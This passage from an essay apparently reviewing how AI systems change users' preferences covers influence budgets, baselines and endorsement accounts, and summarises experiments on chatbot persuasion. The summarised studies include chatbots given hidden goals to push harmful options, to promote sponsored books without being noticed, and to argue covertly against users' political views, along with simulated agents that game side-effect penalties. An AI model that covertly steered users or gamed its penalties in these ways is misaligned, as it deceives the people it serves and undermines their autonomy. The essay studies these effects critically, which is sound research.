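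Measuring the distance first and averaging afterwards avoids this. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, do so in a measure of how far a firm could steer the people who use its platform:

$$P = \max_{f}\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(f)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, and $D_i(f)$ is the expected distance between user $i$'s current data (such as the time she spends on radical videos) and what those data would be if the firm took action $f$. The formula averages this distance over all users and then takes the highest value (strictly, the supremum) over the firm's possible actions. An influence budget needs only the average for the policy the system actually follows. In the example, that average is 0.20 regardless of how the system picks its 500.

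This correction is harder to apply than the original formula, because no reader can be observed both with and without the system. A researcher could pair each user with a similar person who does not use it, but random differences between them would then count as influence. If each share came from 25 choices, the measured shares of two people with the same true preference would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. The researcher would have to compare the result with the gap between pairs in which neither person uses the system. It is easier to measure gaps separately for groups chosen in advance, such as left-leaning and right-leaning readers. Opposite effects can still cancel within a group, so this method gives only a minimum estimate of the influence.

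The sum counts the same gap again at every step, so a gap of 0.05 that opens in the first month and never grows exceeds a budget of 0.30 in the seventh. One could defend this by arguing that a year with altered preferences is worse than a month. But if the budget is meant to limit how far a system moves someone's preferences, each movement should count once, and Mara's total is then 0.20, within the budget. The sum also grows with the number of measurements, and would exceed 1 if the same three months were measured weekly.

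Finally, a budget can be applied only once someone has chosen a distance measure. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence for preferences expressed as probabilities, which would put Mara's third-month gap at about 0.02.

### What counts as doing nothing

All of these measures depend on the baseline, and many systems have no obvious way to do nothing. A feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues (2024) list the baselines that researchers have used to study how social media algorithms amplify content: posts in order of publication, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. They report that researchers disagree about which is most appropriate. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

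None of these baselines is free of influence. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. In the 2022 simulation, users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations, though towards a different region from the one the unpenalised recommenders favoured. Choosing a baseline is even harder when the system is a chatbot. If a worried user asks about a symptom, doing nothing could mean silence, a refusal or a stock reply, and each would leave her in a different state of mind.

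How people behave after someone switches the system off can be a poor baseline, because the system's influence can persist. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching in the other direction had little effect, according to Nature Asia. The University of St.Gallen attributes the difference to accounts that people had begun to follow because of the algorithm and kept following without it. Using opinions after the switch-off as the baseline would therefore have shown hardly any influence. The same mistake with Mara would put her baseline at 55% instead of 60%, and her induced change at 15 points instead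 of 20.

People who have never used a system may still be influenced by it through friends who do. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the gap between what users want and what they would have wanted without the system.

As Carey pointed out, penalizing departures from a baseline creates a new incentive that depends on the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed this with simulated agents in a small grid. When the baseline was the starting state, some agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, because eating it would have been irreversible. Similarly, a system penalized for departures from a person's starting preferences could lock those preferences in.

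Using what would have happened without the agent as the baseline kept the sushi safe but created another problem. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. It then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An app that helps people stop smoking could do the same. If it earns its reward when a user quits, but is then penalized for each month she differs from a baseline in which she still smokes, it gains if she starts again.

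Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to ask at each step what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to undo what it has done. But this works badly when doing nothing would be disastrous. They describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a chatbot's baseline is to fall silent while talking with someone in distress, almost any reply could seem harmless by comparison.

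### A human tutor as the baseline

When a system is meant to influence people, as in education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a different reference, such as a human tutor. Suppose a pupil would spend 20% of her free time reading without any tuition, 40% with a human tutor and 45% with an AI tutor. The AI tutor's gap is 0.25 when measured against no tuition but only 0.05 when measured against the human tutor, so the same cap could allow it to teach.

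The number then measures how far the system's influence departs from a kind that people already accept, rather than how much the system influences the pupil. An AI tutor that left her at 20% would have had no influence on her reading, yet it would show a gap of 0.20. One that brought her to 70% would show a gap of 0.30, even if she and her parents were delighted. The baseline also depends on which tutors are used for comparison. Some tutors put children off mathematics for life, and an AI system that did the same would show a gap of zero when compared with them. A developer would therefore have to specify good tutors, or at least competent ones, and so decide what a pupil ought to come to want.

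### When the baseline is harmful

Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is not enough when a person's existing course is harmful, and mention discrimination, addiction and violence. Suppose a man gambles two evenings a week and, without help, would gamble five by the end of the year. An app that keeps him at two leaves him three evenings away from that baseline, while an app that does nothing as he gets worse leaves him exactly on it. An influence budget would therefore restrict the first app and allow the second.

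The developer could replace the baseline with the course the man would follow with a good counsellor, but this raises the same questions as the tutor example. The developer could also keep the original baseline and penalise the app only for changes in a direction the man does not want. If he asked the app to help him stop gambling, he has made clear that he does not want to gamble more. If he enjoys gambling and has never thought of it as a problem, his present preferences favour the app that does nothing.

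## Judging a change by the person's endorsement or by how it came about

An influence budget cannot settle the gambler's case because it measures only how far his preferences have moved, not what he thinks of his gambling or how he came to enjoy it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think these matter more than whether preferences stay the same. On their views, even a complete change in a person's preferences is no cause for concern if the person approves of it or it came about in an acceptable way.

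### Wanting to want something

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published the best-known account of how people judge their own desires. Course notes from Pomona College define its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. If a person also wants that first-order desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. His example of someone with a second-order desire but no second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand it, but does not want to take the drug.

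Frankfurt then describes several drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants to have the craving. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature without second-order volitions, including animals and young children. On his account, a person has free will if he can make himself act on the desire he wants to act on. Later authors adopted this account of free will as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

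The unwilling addict's craving may last for decades, so it would pass a persistence test even though he would be glad to lose it. An app that weakened it would change what he wants in a way he approves of. The wanton addict has no view of his craving that an app could respect. Many preferences that a feed affects are probably like his. Someone who clicks on posts about cats more often than posts about pandas is unlikely to have an opinion on whether she should.

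Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his desire for the drug, but he would crave it whatever he thought of it, and for that reason Frankfurt denies that his will is free. A heavy user of a chatbot may be in the same position. She says she is happy to spend her evenings talking to it, but this does not show whether she could stop if she changed her mind. The developer would learn more by checking whether users who decided to cut down managed to do so.

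People can also question their approval of a desire. If a second-order volition gives a desire its authority, the volition must get its own authority from somewhere, and a third-order volition would raise the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* report that Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". An AI system could easily produce this kind of satisfaction. Alice's assistant made her content with fast food by soothing the worries that would have made her resist it.

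### Preferences about what to want and how to change

Franklin and colleagues argue that research on AI influence should consider two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or should be. For example, people may have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. Suppose a man wants to enjoy exercise more, but objects to an app that frightens him into it. The app satisfies his meta-preference but violates his preference-change preference.

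Franklin and colleagues hold that both the person's endorsement and how the change came about matter, because a good result does not always justify the means. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argued that subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On his account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine.

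Meta-preferences do not provide a fixed standard either. Franklin and colleagues point out that people settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, who they are with and how the issue is presented. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. For example, a man who loves pop songs but vaguely feels that he ought to like opera has not asked his music app to change his taste.

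### The first reaction and the last

Anyone who relies on a person's approval has to decide when to ask for it. Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, wanted to use people's reactions from before the system has influenced them much. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he starts by observing that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A man explaining an idea is not thinking about his taste in music, but he could immediately answer a question about it.

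Armstrong's proposal uses short hypothetical events, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. Each would lead the person to think about some issue and judge one state of affairs better than another. Armstrong imagines all such events that could happen to someone within, say, a week, and the judgement each would produce. Each event has to be the first in that period, so that no earlier one has affected the judgement. The aim is to get close to an "unvarnished initial reaction" and to give the AI system little power to change the values it is trying to learn.

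One-step hypotheticals are events that raise an issue the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe. She has to think about something new, but nothing else about her changes. Nobody could try every such event on a real person, so the AI system would have to estimate her reactions. Armstrong expects many of these reactions to contradict each other, because phrasing and timing affect people's answers.

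A reader asked Armstrong whether these questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they later defend to stay consistent. He replied that they do a bit of both, but that the later defences don't matter because the questions remain hypothetical. The defences would matter if a developer checked the system's estimates by actually asking people.

Judging change by people's first reactions has two drawbacks. First reactions exclude only recent influence, so someone who has used an assistant for three years may have no uninfluenced reaction left to give. They also leave little room for people to grow to like something, as many coffee lovers did after disliking their first cup.

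Kanwal and Tran ask at the other end. They point out that people may later regret what satisfied them at the time, and may come to value what felt costly. Their limit on a person's dissatisfaction at the end, which they call reflective endorsement, is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's final preferences and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the tolerance. Her dissatisfaction, $D_{\text{refl}}$, is high if, by the end, she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

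Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction. One simple measure is the number of points by which the actual course falls short of the best available one, scored by the person's final preferences. With the scores that Carroll and colleagues gave Bob, ten steps produce these results:

| What the system does | Bob's final preferences | Score of this course | Best available score | Dissatisfaction |
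|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing throughout | Original | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Shows conspiracy content throughout | Changed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shows it for nine steps, then stops | Original | −890 | 100 | 990 |

The constraint allows the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it may also keep him from recovering. If the system has shown him the content for nine steps and then stops, he returns to his original preferences and regrets everything that happened. Unless the tolerance is above 990, the system can meet the constraint only by showing him the content once more. Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this constraint alone, and their influence budget could exclude the conspiracy content from the start.

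### How influence can produce its own approval

Bob's case illustrates a general objection to judging influence by endorsement. An influence that changes what a person wants can also change the standard by which he later judges it, in which case citing his approval to defend it is circular.

The same objection arose in debates about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without coercing or paying them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed to assess a nudge by whether it makes people better off, "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) discusses a problem that Sunstein later raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul. Some nudges lead to experiences that change a person's values, and the person then judges the nudge legitimate only because of that change.

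The problem also arises for people who had no relevant preference to begin with. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein on cases in which "what they like is a product of the nudge". In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is deciding about an operation and will be happy with whichever decision the framing leads him to. Since he would approve of a nudge in either direction, we cannot tell from his approval which direction was better for him.

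*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to behavior. If an AI system can alter preferences, engagement and purchases are not independent evidence that its users are better off. The paper therefore proposes stricter requirements for more influential systems, including reflective endorsement, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. Endorsement alone may not be enough, because a system that can influence what people buy may also influence what they endorse.

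Approval can still be evidence that a change was good, though it may be weak. Suppose that half of the changes an assistant causes are good by some independent standard. People approve of 95% of the good changes, and of 75% of the bad ones because the assistant has also affected their standards. Approval then raises the probability that a change was good only from 50% to 56%, while disapproval raises the probability that it was bad from 50% to 83%. With numbers like these, a developer could treat disapproval as a warning sign without treating approval as enough to justify a change.

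Regret also appears in the labelling rules of *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs that people lose control of their own judgement in real conversations with language models. The rules do not count regret about one's values as a sign of distortion if it has nothing to do with the AI system, and they do not count regret about an action that merely turned out badly.

### Asking Mara at different times

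Defenders of endorsement can try to avoid the circle by asking the person at a different time. Before Mara used the assistant, she said she did not want to read less, but after three months she said she was content.

| Rule | Verdict on the change in Mara's reading |
|---|---|
| Follow her answer from before | Not endorsed |
| Follow her answer after three months | Endorsed |
| Require both answers to be favourable | Not endorsed |
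| Follow her answer after a month without the assistant | Unknown, because nobody asked her |

Asking beforehand avoids the circularity, at least for this assistant, because it had not yet influenced her. But it leaves the decision to people when they know least about the new preference. Diana, when tired, would refuse a nudge to exercise, though she later values it, and a pupil who finds novels dull cannot say what it would be like to love them. Some people, like Thomas, have no answer to the question.

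Asking about methods would avoid some of these difficulties. Mara could have said at the start that the assistant may suggest new things but may not hide long articles from her. She would not have needed to foresee what she would end up wanting.

Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period as an alternative. Asking repeatedly would show when a person's answer changed, which may help identify the cause. But someone has to decide how to combine conflicting answers. If a researcher asked Bob once before the change and then every month for a year, he would object once and approve twelve times. A majority rule would therefore favour influence that starts early, much as real-time reward does.

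If every answer had to be favourable, the original Bob could veto a change, but so could the tired Diana. Carroll and colleagues considered a similar rule, under which a policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person may come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would probably often recommend inaction.

A period without the system can reveal that a person's approval depended on using it daily. If Mara lost the assistant and came to regret her three months with it, her earlier contentment would be a weak reason to accept the change. Continued contentment would be harder to interpret, because she might have accepted the change on reflection or the assistant might have permanently altered her standards. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that outlasted the conversations,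 so a pause may not restore a person's earlier standards. The pause can also affect what people say about the change, because they may miss a daily habit for a while after losing it.

Mara's first answer was about how much she wanted to read, while her second was about how she felt. She may have been content because she had not noticed that she was reading less. It would be better to tell her that she now picked long articles 40% of the time, while similar people picked them 60% of the time, and then ask whether she accepted the difference. If she said yes, ignorance of the change would no longer explain her approval, but the assistant's effect on her standards still might.

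### Changes that people determine for themselves

Changing when people are asked whether they endorse a change cannot remove the circularity, so some philosophers look at how people acquire their attitudes. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural accounts of autonomy, such as Frankfurt's, which examine how a person's desires fit together, from procedural accounts, which examine how those desires formed. It treats the two as different responses to the regress.

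On such a view, people can be autonomous without inventing their own values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required this, because social and cultural influences affect everyone deeply. According to the entry, people need only be able to assess their values critically, though manipulation and social conditioning can interfere with this ability.

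Nora Ammann made a similar argument about AI in 2023, in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and the post series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. Ammann concludes that developers have to ensure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

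For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change came about. Whether the change was good is a confusing question, because the values a person would use to answer it have changed too. Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
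- Finley watches many jazz videos because a recommender system offers them. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

Ammann suggests that these cases differ in how much the person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel acted on his own suspicion and could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her control. Finley's case is ambiguous. Finley did not set out to like jazz, the company's commercial interests affected the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley the way the cult coerced Elsa.

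This account at least partly avoids circularity, because Elsa's love of jazz doesn't affect whether she could have left the cult, which an investigator could look into by talking to former members. But the ability to stop helps only people who notice that something is happening. Mara could have asked for more long articles or stopped using the assistant at any time. Unlike Daniel, she was not trying to acquire a new taste, and the change went against what she wanted. Her case is closest to Finley's, especially if nobody told her that her reading had changed.

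The developer might reply that Mara chose every video herself. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats moral responsibility for actions and attitudes as a separate question from what makes a desire fully a person's own. Mara may be responsible for her clicks even if the assistant produced the preference behind them.

### Binding a future self

Self-determination is harder to apply when people use it to restrict themselves. A reader commenting on Ammann's argument imagined a pill that pays $1 million but makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer and more likely to take another. Someone might take one and sign a legal agreement limiting what their future self may do. The future self then objects to the agreement, which the earlier self made deliberately, knowing this would happen. The commenter did not know whether that would be legitimate.

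Alice's instruction to her assistant has the same structure. She set a rule against unhealthy food and later tried to cancel it. The assistant should refuse her request if what matters is that she determined the rule herself, but help her order if what matters is that she can change course. A developer could compromise by delaying the cancellation by a day, but Ammann's account gives no basis for choosing one day over one month.

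The same commenter pointed out that antidepressants can change people's values chemically, and few would call the change illegitimate if patients take them voluntarily. But if a patient agrees to take a drug without knowing that it will give him schizophrenia, his consent does not make the change legitimate. Self-determination therefore seems to require some knowledge of the likely effects.

Another reader questioned whether people always need to be able to change course. Some changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might want to commit to the whole crossing, and a wiser version of herself might agree. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that a person has a single wiser self, or that anyone could know what that self would accept. Ammann also conceded that a standard of legitimacy would sometimes exclude good changes, but thought that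 giving up the standard risked much worse.

### Learning and genuine value change

Changes due to learning are easier to judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if people's preferences change only because they learn about the world, an AI system can aim at what those people would prefer if better informed. They suggest that a system might also infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values.

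Kanwal and Tran propose a related limit on the system's methods, under which the expected factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences may not increase from one step to the next. They apply this only to facts, not to moral disagreement. A developer could check it without asking whether the person approves, but it would not detect a system that changed people's tastes without misleading them, such as one that led Finley to love jazz through videos that contain no errors.

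*Who's in Charge?* also treats some changes as acceptable. Its rules do not count a change as distortion if the AI system corrects a user's factual misunderstanding and the user's values adjust, or if it helps a user articulate values they already held. The rules are less helpful in harder cases. One exempts what appears to be "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption", so whoever applies it still has to decide what is genuine.

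Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "genuine value change" for cases in which even a person's informed preferences change, through drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience. No amount of information settles these cases. The career-minded man who had a child and turned down a promotion is an example, because his new priorities are neither better nor worse informed than his old ones.

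A system that serves only a person's current priorities may end up manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that avoiding this requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate change, and that it is not obvious how to do so. A developer could instead combine the preferences the person has at different times, but would have to decide how much weight to give each. This approach also ignores what makes someone the same person over time.

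They propose aligning an assistant with agreed standards for what a good assistant does. A careers adviser, for instance, can help a client compare two jobs honestly without deciding which of his past or present priorities are the right ones. But people would still have to agree on whether a good assistant may encourage him to reconsider those priorities.

### Stable preferences formed under deprivation

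People also adjust what they want to what they can get. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that people with such adaptive preferences typically scale back their desires to what is probable, or at least possible. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour, the social theorist Jon Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous.

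According to Carroll and colleagues, Elster was concerned with changes that people don't intend. A runner with a bad knee who teaches herself to enjoy swimming also adapts to her circumstances, but she does so on purpose. Under Ammann's account, her change would be acceptable for the same reason as Daniel's.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticised the use of adaptive preferences to guide policy. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. Her list of central human capabilities, meaning things that everyone should be able to do or be, includes many that women in the past did not want for themselves. To limit paternalism, she argues that policy should aim to give people these opportunities and let them decide whether to use them. A woman could decline paid work, for example,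 but she would have a real chance of getting it. Nussbaum acknowledges that her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning in a way that does not match how many people live.

An adaptive preference can last a lifetime without any influence from AI, and the person may sincerely endorse it. It would pass a persistence test and match what the person would want without the system, but critics of such preferences would still give it less authority than one formed with real alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites this as a reason not to align AI with revealed preferences, because the system could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. For example, women in one town might rarely click on ads for well-paid jobs because local employers have never hired women for them. A job site with a strict influence budget would have to leave that pattern almost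 unchanged.

Discounting people's preferences because of their circumstances is also risky. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, discusses whether to define these preferences by a lack of autonomy or a lack of well-being, and argues that the autonomy definition is especially likely to lead others to discount deprived people's own perspectives. She suggests that a definition could refer to well-being and still allow for cultural differences in what well-being means. If the job site decided that poor users did not really want the jobs they clicked on, it could justify overriding almost any choice they made. It could instead show the women more jobs that pay well without hiding the others, which fits Nussbaum's emphasis on opportunity.

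An AI system can also create the conditions that people adapt to. If Mara's assistant offered her fewer and fewer long articles, she may have stopped wanting them because she rarely saw any. If it offered as many as before, something else explains the change. A reviewer could check the assistant's logs to see what it had offered, without relying on Mara's approval.

### What each view needs from a definition of stability

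The endorsement view does not require ordinary preferences to be stable. The unwilling addict could lose his craving overnight and be delighted. But the view does require some stability in the standard people use to judge their preferences, especially against changes caused by the system whose influence they are judging.

A developer who relies on endorsement therefore also needs to test whether the assistant changes people's meta-preferences. For example, she could randomly give the assistant to 1,000 of 2,000 people and ask all of them every few months how much they would like to read. If that amount fell further among people with the assistant than among the rest, the assistant would have partly caused its users' approval of reading less, and she should give that approval less weight.

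The process view can ignore whether a preference lasts and whether the person approves of it, because Elsa's love of jazz may be lifelong and heartfelt without being legitimate. It still needs a baseline to show whether a system contributed to a change, and a record of what the system did and what the person knew at the time. The person's choices alone do not provide that record, which is also why a developer who has only those choices could not apply the advice of Keswani and colleagues on changing moral judgements.

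On the process view, the cause of a change matters more than its size. If a pupil asks a tutor to help her enjoy books and could stop at any time, a 40-point rise in her reading may be legitimate, but even a 2-point rise may not be if the tutor lied to her. An influence budget of 10 points would forbid the 40-point rise and allow the 2-point rise.

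## Do people's preferences withstand AI influence?

How much these accounts differ in practice depends partly on whether people's preferences withstand unintended influence. If they do not, removing a system's incentive to change preferences is not enough, and developers also need something like an influence budget.

Many recent experiments are relevant to whether people's preferences withstand AI influence, but most test something narrower. Some measure beliefs, others measure choices, and few measure what people want after they stop using an AI system.

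### Purchases and personal decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants considered hypothetical situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel between friends. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four on a ten-point scale before and after talking to the chatbot. The first chatbot tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of making a particular harmful option more attractive, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

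In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with either manipulative chatbot and 13% of the time with the neutral one. In the financial situations, they switched around 60% of the time with the manipulative chatbots. The paper gives the neutral chatbot's figure as 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but either is far below 60%. The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

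Sabour and colleagues measured preferences directly, but these were not entirely the participants' own, because each scenario told participants what an imaginary user needed and could afford. Someone who came to favour an overpriced tracker may have changed her mind about what it does rather than what she wants from a tracker. The study had no follow-up. It also had no group that rated the options twice without a chatbot, so some of the switching in the neutral group may be noise.

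In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they would actually receive. The researchers picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, an unusually clear baseline.

| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book |
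|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, so most people who had kept a book still wanted it after learning about the steering.

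On the endorsement view, this counts only weakly in favour of the chatbot's influence, because about two-thirds of participants had preferred a dollar to their book in the first place. Salvi and colleagues measured choices within a single session, so their results do not show whether anyone's taste in books changed.

### How long persuasion lasts

Research on political attitudes has followed people for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to provide facts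 and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

A US experiment in 2024 found smaller effects on support for presidential candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump when the chatbot supported him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris when it supported her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, reports that roughly one-third of the shift persisted after a month. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

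Some of the researchers behind the UK study later compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Five to ten months after their conversation, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, relative to people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

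In the same paper's experiment on behaviour, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, and the researchers detected no effect from the conversation.

These figures do not fit a constant rate of fading. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but about 14% of AI's effect on attitudes remained at the ten-month follow-up. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that most of the change fades and a small part lasts.

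Support for a policy is a preference, but it usually rests on beliefs about what the policy would do. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. When AI was limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Much of the measured change may therefore be a response to new beliefs, as in the fluoride toothpaste example.

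### Covert steering in everyday use

All these political experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

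For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Two other groups used the same assistant without these instructions, and one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert steering moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

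One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the steered group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity does not fully explain the difference, because users whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, yet were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be a weak form of persuasion. Steered users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than unsteered users did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

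This is strong evidence that one kind of preference can largely withstand one kind of deliberate steering. But the instructions were restrained, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. A system may also have many more opportunities to influence other preferences. A reading assistant like Mara's can influence a reader's taste every time she asks for a recommendation, without waiting for the subject to come up.

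The final survey took place as the eight weeks ended, so it does not show whether even the small effect lasted. An earlier part of the study provides a hint. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version raised opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

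### Changes that nobody asked the system to make

Both comparison groups in the covert steering study also used the assistant, so the study could not detect any effect the assistant had on all participants. Several experiments have tested whether a chatbot can change what people want through its manner alone.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions still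 ended the month 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. Repeated use may therefore change a preference that one conversation does not. Nobody had instructed the warm versions to increase demand for AI companionship, so the change seems to be a by-product, although this warmth is clearly meant to attract people. Kirk and colleagues measured the change at the end of the month of daily use, and it might have faded afterwards.

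Flattery can have a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and others used no chatbot for the study. At the end, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. People with the affirming chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70.

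Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the affirming chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The three-week trial measured people's stated preferences and feelings while they used the chatbot, but not after they lost access.

Results on personalisation are mixed. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a language model daily for five days. Those with a personalised model differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had mostly null effects.

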